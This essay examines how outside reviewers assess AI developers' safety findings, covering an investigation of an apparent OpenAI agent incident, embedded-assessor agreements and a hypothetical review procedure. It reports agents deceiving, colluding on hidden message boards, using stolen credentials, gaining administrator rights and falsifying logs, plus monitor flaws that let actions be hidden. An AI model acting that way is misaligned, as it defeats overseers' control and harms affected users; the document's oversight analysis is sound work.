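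To check how complete this larger set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A review panel could use the same method to check a developer's claim to have handed over everything, provided it can draw its sample from a separate record.

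Before starting, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another one.

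In July, METR had described a fuller investigation that, according to The Decoder, would also trace the behaviour back to the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The public learned a good deal about what the agents had done from the August investigation, which was of the narrower kind, but it included no ruling on whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

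OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of its systems after 13 July. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had obtained administrator rights over systems that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out because they had no transcripts from that week.

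About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the attack as a sensible precaution. As a result, the investigators couldn't run the model again under different conditions, though they could read what it had done.

### Reading the records with AI

The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. A transcript of two million tokens contains around 1.5 million words, which would take one person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

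They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check properly. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

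A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to look again, it suggested that the first analysis might have made what the agent did sound too alarming, since the other agents on the message board had approved it.

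GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. A human panellist with that connection to a case would have to withdraw from it. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A rival company's model would have been less connected to the events, but using one would presumably have meant showing that company OpenAI's confidential records.

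The investigators depended on OpenAI for the tools as well as the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking initially interfered with their work, and OpenAI had to give them access without the filters. Between the first visit and the last, it also raised the limit on the amount of text they could process per minute tenfold. METR could have afforded the computing, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, but it still needed OpenAI to provide the unfiltered model.

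OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, while the confidential version had over a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. Readers can also see that OpenAI removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, no other redaction mattered to the conclusions.

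The company also commented on the report's tone and emphasis, and the investigators made some changes. They admitted that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this worry, but an investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't have had it.

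### Testing OpenAI's monitors

While that investigation was going on, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI on a separate assignment, to test the system that monitors its agents for misbehaviour. The test ran from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them, and the devices they used had to stay in the building.

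The external evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get around security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not checked the fixes.

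OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't reveal what it had redacted. Some secrecy was reasonable, since a detailed account of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and perhaps future models that learned from it. But that argument is weaker once the company has fixed the flaw, and it doesn't explain why readers couldn't know that something had been redacted.

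These terms still improved access, though not publication rights. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked mostly through the interface OpenAI provides to outside developers, with extra access to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

### What METR asked for

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Neither pledge settled what would happen if an evaluator wanted to publish something the company considered a trade secret.

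Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with past dealings told the agency that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. Companies also feared that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. This gave the companies some grounds for caution, although METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

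METR published its own proposal for alignment assessments in October. These examine whether a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend, and METR wanted evaluators to work out the worst plausible results if a developer's agents did this. According to Mother Jones, METR thought evaluators should ideally be able to use the company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same question would. This would include the training code and the simulated environments in which models practise.

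Access to the training system would let an evaluator change one thing at a time. Suppose a model sometimes deletes records of its mistakes. An evaluator who has only the finished model can measure how often this happens, but one who can also use the training system could retrain a small copy without the tasks that seem to reward concealment and check whether the deletions stop. The result would be much better evidence of whether the developer's proposed remedy will work.

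METR also asked developers to allow private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It had managed only one private staff interview before publishing its 2025 review of Anthropic.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

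The arrangement covers Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, so it is much broader than a review of one report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment. Neither account gives an end date or mentions a list of approved employees.

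Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, having given up the veto it held over METR's earlier reviews, including the one by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Excluding model architecture could still cause problems, because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, which makes it harder to monitor. Anyone assessing Anthropic's monitoring would want to know whether the company was moving towards such a design, but competitors would want to know too. METR could say publicly that the missing information limited its conclusions, but it couldn't ask anyone to rule that Anthropic should provide it.

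One existing redaction would be a good test of the agreement. According to The Next Web, Anthropic left an incident out of its public risk report for August, although its own model had assessed the incident as important and publishable in some form. METR's team should be able to review the incident and say publicly whether it agrees with the redaction.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the much smaller task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, after publishing a trial review of the previous one. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

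Anthropic at first placed SecureBio at the lowest level. Soni's corrected French version of the Reuters report, *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*, omits this because Anthropic had deleted it from its announcement. The correction doesn't show whether SecureBio now has better terms. Anthropic did say its other partnerships came with less access and weaker publication rights than METR's, and that it would consider expanding SecureBio's after the review.

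Some security specialists doubted that even METR had enough people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that a small team with an employee's access also gets an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of its time trying to keep up. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was far more enthusiastic and hoped that other developers would copy the arrangement.

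Krell's objection is strongest if people expect METR to certify that nothing is wrong. Six people can investigate a few important claims in depth, and they can choose which ones after they arrive. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell pointed out that bank examiners work in larger teams and draw on decades of established practice. They also work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish its opinion.

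### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each organisation's access depends on its assignment.

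METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and warnings from OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities within that run, according to thezvi's account of OpenAI's announcement. The two sides had also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but hadn't settled what it would cover.

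OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. The choice of a single run matters because OpenAI trains many models, and the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. METR could do its job perfectly and still miss a similar model unless that model came out of the largest run.

Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training. OpenAI will give it selected models, test results, documents and contact with approved researchers, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have more access and could see how test results affect decisions to release a model. That second stage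 would be closer to reviewing a safety decision, because a company can run excellent tests without acting on the results.

Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models. Its researchers will use its software to monitor the training of OpenAI's models and help correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's staff. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire isn't well placed to give the public an independent opinion of models it is helping OpenAI fix.

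### Apollo and the attestation rule

Apollo Research has the most fully described agreement. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will assess four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

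The third claim is probably the hardest to check. OpenAI will show Apollo behaviour that its monitors flagged, but actions the monitors missed have no flag. The summer exercise had revealed a way to hide hundreds of actions. Apollo would need to estimate how much the monitors miss, perhaps by planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 45 of 50 planted examples, an empty log would be fairly good evidence against obvious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against misbehaviour by a model that had learned to avoid the monitors.

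OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential material from the reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them, and will list questions it couldn't assess.

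OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an engineer outside that group wanted to report that managers had ignored a warning, the company would know he was talking to Apollo before he could make his report.

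Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it was slowing down training. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing, or check the monitor's logs for a gap. If it finds one, it can publish what it found. If OpenAI has withheld the logs on security grounds and declines to confirm the engineer's statement, readers will learn that a statement went unconfirmed but perhaps not what it was about.

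The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can misremember or repeat gossip, and a company should have a chance to correct a false claim before an assessor publishes it. A formal attestation is also useful to the public, because OpenAI would be vouching for a specific fact and its reputation would suffer badly if the fact proved false. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep a claim out of the report if no document supports it, whereas a rule that protected only accuracy could let Apollo publish the claim with OpenAI's denial.

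Apollo has commercial interests that could affect its assessment. It is a public benefit corporation, a business with a legally stated social purpose, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* advertises Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents. Apollo might gain from finding OpenAI's monitors inadequate, but it might also hope to have OpenAI as a customer. In an article published eight days before the agreements, Apollo argued that evaluators need persistent, deep access to check the same kinds of claims. Four months with selected staff is long by the standards of this field, but it is hardly the persistent access Apollo said evaluators need.

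### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Researchers immediately compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots". Internal messages would also help, since people discuss problems there that they never put in a formal report.

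Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the company was retreating from its promise. According to thezvi, they had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing them concerned improper sharing of information during outside safety work. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, but nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against their former employer, but they also saw the negotiations from the inside. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make the remaining staff more cautious about talking to Apollo.

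thezvi pointed out another gap. None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomed the agreements, called the four organisations good choices and hoped that the pilots would lead to something closer to the original pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

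Her argument has some force. An assessor who wants to know whether a training run rewarded deception may learn more from the run's data than from many Slack messages. But it depends on OpenAI and the assessor already knowing which claims matter. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was too narrow, and the investigators had to ask for more.

The November agreements will take some time to produce findings. If Apollo started on the day it signed, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. The October summary of the monitoring exercise shows that this kind of work can find real flaws. In its November review, METR already disputed whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

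### What obliges developers to accept review

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own assessors and were free to have none. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories agreed to internal controls, outside auditing and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company can overrule an auditor who considers its controls inadequate. thezvi finds it plausible that OpenAI's programme satisfies the accord even though it falls short of Altman's pledge.

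State legislation could make the audit compulsory. SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual outside audits from 2028. This would stop a developer from skipping the audit in a bad year, but requiring an audit doesn't by itself make the auditor's opinion binding. If the auditor concludes that a developer broke its own safety rules and the developer denies it, a public authority still has to decide whether to act.

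In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers, similar to the way the federal FRONTIER Act would license verifiers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A private organisation could have denied a developer that defence by refusing certification, but a court would still have decided the lawsuit.

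The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and would have let people report auditors' misconduct. A developer could use such a system to complain that an auditor had taken money from a competitor. The system would be much less useful if the developer and an honest auditor disagreed about whether ten successes in fifty tests made a model dangerous.

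A lawsuit may force OpenAI to disclose its records before any audit law does. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In an American civil case, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other, including internal messages, so the state's lawyers might get to read the Slack conversations that OpenAI's chosen assessors can't. A judge or jury would decide the disputed facts, though probably long after the models involved had become obsolete.

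The European Union has the most detailed rules on who decides. Its AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, require access to the model and its source code, and evaluate the model itself or through experts it appoints, who may include panel members.

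If the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The panel advises, but the Commission makes the decision. The developer has a right to be heard first, normally with at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can act sooner in an emergency. The Commission must also give its reasons.

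A developer that still disagrees can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. Suing doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so a withdrawn model would stay off the European market unless the judges ordered otherwise. EU courts also tend to give the Commission some latitude on complicated technical questions. They check whether it established the facts properly, considered the relevant evidence and avoided obvious errors, but they generally don't substitute their own scientific judgment. If both sides' experts had made a reasonable case about what a model could do, the Commission would probably win.

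## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Stockbrokers and Wikipedia's editors have to obey the bodies that review their cases, but no private reviewer can yet make an AI developer change a safety finding.

| | Who appoints and pays | Who can bring a case | Evidence seen | Decision rule | Published reasons | Binding force | Further appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee | Editors elect unpaid volunteers | Any editor | Mostly public edits, some private material | Majority of active arbitrators who haven't recused | Yes, with signed votes | Binds editors but not the Wikimedia Foundation | None, but editors can ask the committee to reconsider |
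| Wikimedia Foundation's Case Review Committee | The Foundation's chief lawyer appoints unpaid volunteers | The accused or the complainant | The Foundation's case file | Majority of at least five members | No, only totals and overturned sanctions | Can overturn a sanction, with the chief lawyer's formal approval | None |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees chosen by Meta appoint members; Meta pays through a trust | Users (posts only) or Meta | The post, its history and what Meta discloses | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | Yes | Binding on posts, advisory on rules | None |
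| FINRA | Member firms pay; a FINRA lawyer sits with two panellists, usually from the industry | FINRA's enforcement department; either side can appeal | Testimony and documents from both sides | Majority, on what is more likely than not | Yes | Binding under federal law | FINRA's council, the SEC, then a federal court |
| Developers' ban appeals | The developer's own staff | The banned user | Account records and the user's explanation | Staff judgment | No, only some totals | The developer decides | Usually only a court |
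| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Anthropic invites METR, which takes no payment | Anthropic or its trust | The report and other material Anthropic shares | METR's own judgment | Yes, though Anthropic could have blocked them | None | None |
| Embedded assessors | The developer chooses them; METR and Transluce take no payment | Nobody; developer and assessor agree on the scope | Internal models and records, within agreed limits | The assessor's own judgment | Planned, with redactions | None | None on findings |

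### Where consensus works and where it stalls

Consensus works best when everyone can check the same evidence and nobody minds leaving the question open for a while, as is often the case for Wikipedia's editors. A panel reviewing an unreleased model has a deadline, and some of its members may not have seen the confidential tests. If an academic objects that the model's failures prove little, and an engineer replies that confidential results settle the matter, the academic can't judge the reply, and the two may stop arguing without agreeing.

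Leaving a question open also favours one side. If editors reach no consensus on banning someone, that person stays. If reviewers reach no consensus on a model, the developer releases it unless release requires approval. Whoever benefits from the default has little reason to compromise, which is probably why none of the panels in the table relies on consensus alone. Even the Oversight Board tries to reach consensus but votes if its members can't agree.

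Weighing arguments instead of counting votes protects a well-informed minority, but it also favors whoever keeps replying. An editor with a full-time job may abandon a long argument, and the person closing the discussion may then treat the other side's last point as unanswered. An AI developer could outlast its critics more easily because it can pay people to reply. METR withdrew many objections to Anthropic's reports after hearing the company's answers. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wore METR down, and in March 2026 METR listed the objections it had dropped. A consensus process for AI would need a similar list, because a critic who stops replying may have been persuaded or may have run out of time.

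Agreement on a conclusion can also hide disagreement about the evidence. In its March review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's own misconduct was "very low but not negligible". But it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. If a panel had voted only on whether the risk was very low, the public would have seen unanimous agreement. Reviewers can avoid this by seeking consensus on each claim separately, much as Wikipedia's arbitrators vote on each finding.

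### What an appeal can correct

Appeals work well for correcting mistakes that reviewers can see in the existing record. The D.C. Circuit could see that the SEC hadn't answered two of John Saad's arguments, and Wikipedia's arbitrators could see that Fram's file didn't justify a ban.

Review bodies are much less useful when the mistake is an omission from the record. Members of the Wikimedia Foundation's review committee read case files written by the team whose decision they are reviewing, and the foundation's charter describes their work as a "close collaboration" with designated staff.

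Suppose a developer's staff wrongly clear 10 out of 100 dangerous models. An appeal panel that erred independently at the same rate would catch nine of the ten. But if nine of the mistakes happened because an alarming test result was missing from the file, a panel reading the same file would miss all nine. OpenAI has described outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation", but it offers little such protection if the company chooses everything the outsiders see.

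In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research only because of extra evidence from outside the report. That evidence favoured Anthropic, but it could just as easily have counted against the company.

METR thought Anthropic's claim was true but that Anthropic hadn't shown it to be true. An appeal court often considers only whether the first decision-maker was justified, while people worried about a model mainly want to know whether it is dangerous. A review body for safety findings should probably assess both whether a finding is correct and whether the developer has justified it, because a developer that reached the right conclusion from poor evidence may reach the wrong one about its next model.

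The Case Review Committee and the Oversight Board both accept cases from people who think the original decision was too lenient. Outsiders have no such route at FINRA or Anthropic, so an appeal can correct a lenient decision there only if someone inside the organization can bring it.

### Whether published reasons constrain later decisions

Published reasons constrain a decision-maker most when another body can compare them with a later decision and send that decision back. Decisions by FINRA's panels and the SEC can be reviewed this way in every contested case. The Oversight Board's panels treat earlier rulings as highly persuasive, but Meta can change the rules they apply. Anthropic doesn't have to change anything in response to METR's reasons.

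Even without a higher authority, reasons can have some effect if the decision-maker specifies where they stop applying. Anthropic argued in its 2025 sabotage report that its assessment would also hold for future models within a specified scope (METR, 2025). If it later built a model outside that scope, any reader could point out that the model needed a new argument. Only Anthropic could decide to write one, but it would have trouble claiming that the old one was enough.

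Strict precedent would work badly for AI because the field changes so fast. A ruling that a model was safe because it failed certain tests is of little use once newer models pass them. Wikipedia gives an old ruling weight only as far as its reasons still apply, and this practice fits AI better.

Criticism of methods should stay relevant longer than verdicts on particular models. METR's objection to the coarse answer options in Anthropic's staff survey applies to any later survey that reuses them. METR also drew on its earlier research, in which it had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. People are well calibrated if, for example, the things they consider 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. Adding more answer options doesn't solve the calibration problem, so Anthropic would also need other evidence.

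Reviewers can build a similar record about their working conditions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says Transluce will report what additional access its staff request, what OpenAI approves or declines, and how this affects their conclusions. Transluce will describe these conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If OpenAI gives Transluce a type of record that it later denies to another assessor, the second assessor can ask why. Banned users can't make this kind of argument because they rarely know why the company restored someone else's account.

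### Four parts of independence

A review body's independence depends on who funds it, who appoints its reviewers, who controls its access to evidence, and who controls what it publishes. It can be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides its devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions.

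The firms FINRA regulates pay for it, but they can't stop it from seeking a penalty or publishing a decision. Meta can't take back money it has given the Oversight Board's trust, yet it withheld information about cross-check from the Board. Mythos 5 had better access than METR's reviewers, but it belongs to Anthropic.

Of the four, access and publication probably matter most for a contested finding. If a reviewer sees the evidence and publishes it, other experts can check the work even if the reviewer was paid, whereas they can't do much with an unpaid reviewer's assurance. But access and publication tend to conflict, because a reviewer who sees more confidential material has more to redact. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results. The group that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case from the outside had far less to keep secret, but also far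 less evidence to work with.

The timing of publication also matters. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which concerns time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal and sensible for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's argument is weak, since readers can't use that to attack anyone. If a company could delay a report until it had dealt with every criticism, it could delay it until it had replaced the model.

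Even the right to publish without approval has limits. METR had that right for its report on four developers but warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and any of the four could have withdrawn without anyone noticing.

Appointment includes choosing the organisation as well as its staff. A developer that picks its own reviewer can choose one it expects to be lenient, and a reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the developer. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI could give assessors very different amounts of time and access. Some variation is reasonable, because testing a monitor and studying a training run require different records, but differing terms make it harder for assessors to insist on a common minimum.

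Transluce can escalate a disagreement about access or redactions from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. The committee, which sits above the executives, will also receive the full findings, including anything redacted from the public version.

The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors don't also sit on the company's board. They are Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI named as the committee's chair in 2024. Kolter is therefore better placed than most of his colleagues to rule against the company. But if the committee rules against an assessor, the assessor's only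 recourse outside OpenAI is to tell the public that a restriction affected its conclusions.

### Who the peers are

Peer review on Wikipedia draws on many people, most of whom have little at stake in any one case. An editor who loses an argument about a medieval battle loses little more than the time he spent on it. If an arbitrator has quarrelled with him before, another can take over. The volunteers have biases and friendships, but few would make or lose money from the result.

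The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts roughly five frontier AI developers, and they compete for the same customers and staff. A developer judging a rival's model has reasons to be both too harsh and too lenient, so observers would find it hard to tell whether a harsh or lenient verdict was honest.

Rivals can still produce useful evidence about each other. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI described this as the first exercise of its kind, and it is the closest that AI developers have come to peer review. But it was easier than reviewing a disputed release. The models were already public, so neither company could delay the other's product, and neither had to decide whether the other had applied its safety rules correctly. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that rivals could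 judge each other's decisions fairly.

Academics and non-profits have less to gain from a delay, though many know people at the developers or might want to work there. OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors, published in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A waiting period can stop a reviewer from moving straight into a job at the company, but the field has few other employers, so some of the best candidates will refuse to review anything if the wait is long.

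The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. The argument for independence from developers is strong, since civil servants don't rely on them for repeat work. But governments have their own interests, such as keeping ahead of a rival country, and may want a model for their armed forces. Their speed would depend on whether they could hire enough experts at public-sector salaries.

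### Which lessons carry over

Some of Wikipedia's practices would work well for AI developers because they don't depend on who the reviewers are. Any panel can record separate votes on the finding, the rule and the remedy, publish its reasons and let a party ask a member to step aside. Recusal also requires enough qualified substitutes, because if each seat belongs to a developer, removing one rival's member gives the others more influence.

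Electing reviewers from among their peers carries over less easily to AI developers. Wikipedia's editors write the rules, live under them and choose the people who enforce them. The public also relies on Wikipedia's articles, but anyone who dislikes an article can usually try to change it. If AI developers elected a review panel, the people most at risk from a dangerous model would mostly have no vote and no way to correct the result. Developers share some of the risk, as the owners of nuclear plants did after Three Mile Island, but each also keeps the profits from its own releases.

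Wikipedia's separation of conduct from content helps with only part of an AI dispute, because reviewers may also have to judge what the model can do. They need scientific expertise for that, and they need it quickly if the model is about to become public. A volunteer working five hours a week may be able to review a harassment file, but probably can't examine millions of words of test records.

Volunteer communities are a better model for disputed account bans. There are many of these cases, they are often similar, and a reviewer can usually restore an account without putting anyone in danger. Ordinary users and security researchers could help choose the reviewers, and the panel could publish anonymised reasons that later users could cite. Bans for planning violence would need trained staff and stricter confidentiality, since someone might be hurt before the panel could correct a wrongly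 restored account.

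## A procedure for a contested safety finding, and where it fails

Most parts of a procedure for reviewing a contested safety finding already exist, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) combine many of them in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. In their design, licensed verifiers test AI systems, and a separate authority rules on disputes over access to evidence. If the developer contests a finding, a panel of verifiers who took no part in the original evaluation re-examines it.

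### The Heron dispute

The model Heron, its developer and all the numbers in this dispute are invented. The developer plans to release Heron on 1 June. Under the developer's safety policy, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it can break into a well-defended company network, without human help, in at least 20% of attempts. Such a model can go only to vetted security firms. The developer's staff tested Heron on a simulated network, and it succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts, so the company found that it was below the threshold. An embedded assessor then gave Heron better tools and more computing time, and it succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts. The developer replied that its policy covered the model, not software that somebody might attach to it.

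The assessor files a contested finding on 12 May. The filing must identify the disputed claim, give the evidence against it and specify what result would settle the matter. This is easier if the developer has already published a "claim inventory", which lists each safety claim with the version of the model tested, the test environment, the tools attached and the remaining uncertainties. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls for an inventory from anyone who publishes such claims at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The inventory for Heron would show that the developer tested the model without extra tools, so both sides would know that they had measured different things.

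On the same day, the developer has to deposit a sealed copy of the model, the test software and the logs with an outside host. A sealed copy would have let investigators run new tests on the model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face attack. The logs should come from a system the model can't edit, because *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in that incident falsified their own activity logs.

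A duty panellist then decides whether Heron can be released on 1 June as planned. The panellist reads the filing within two days and asks whether it rests on real evidence and whether it would change the outcome if it were correct. If both are true, the public release waits for up to 28 days. Unlike most of FINRA's sanctions, this restriction applies during the review, because a bad release can't be undone. The hold lapses on 11 June unless the panel extends it and gives reasons, so the panel can't block Heron by being slow.

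An administrator draws five panellists by lot from a standing list of 24. Vishwarupe and colleagues would disqualify a reviewer who has written a paper with the people under review in the past five years, taken money from them in the past two, or held a significant stake in the company. A close relative on the company's staff would also disqualify the reviewer. The same rules should cover ties to the assessor, whose reputation is also at risk.

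The panel asks the host to run Heron another 60 times, using the assessor's tools on the developer's network. Heron succeeds 14 times, or 23%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 36%.

The panellists then vote separately on fact, rule and remedy. On the fact, three conclude that Heron with these tools succeeds at least 20% of the time, and two think the evidence can't show this. On the rule, four hold that the threshold covers tools an attacker could easily build, and the fifth, who was in the majority on the fact, sides with the developer. All five agree that the developer's original 40 attempts didn't justify its finding, whatever Heron's true success rate.

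All five members must accept the majority's answers on fact and rule when they vote on the remedy. Otherwise the two who doubted the fact could join the one who rejected the rule and defeat any restriction 3–2, even though the panel had found that Heron crossed the threshold. On this basis, the panel rules 4–1 that Heron can be released to vetted security firms but not to the public.

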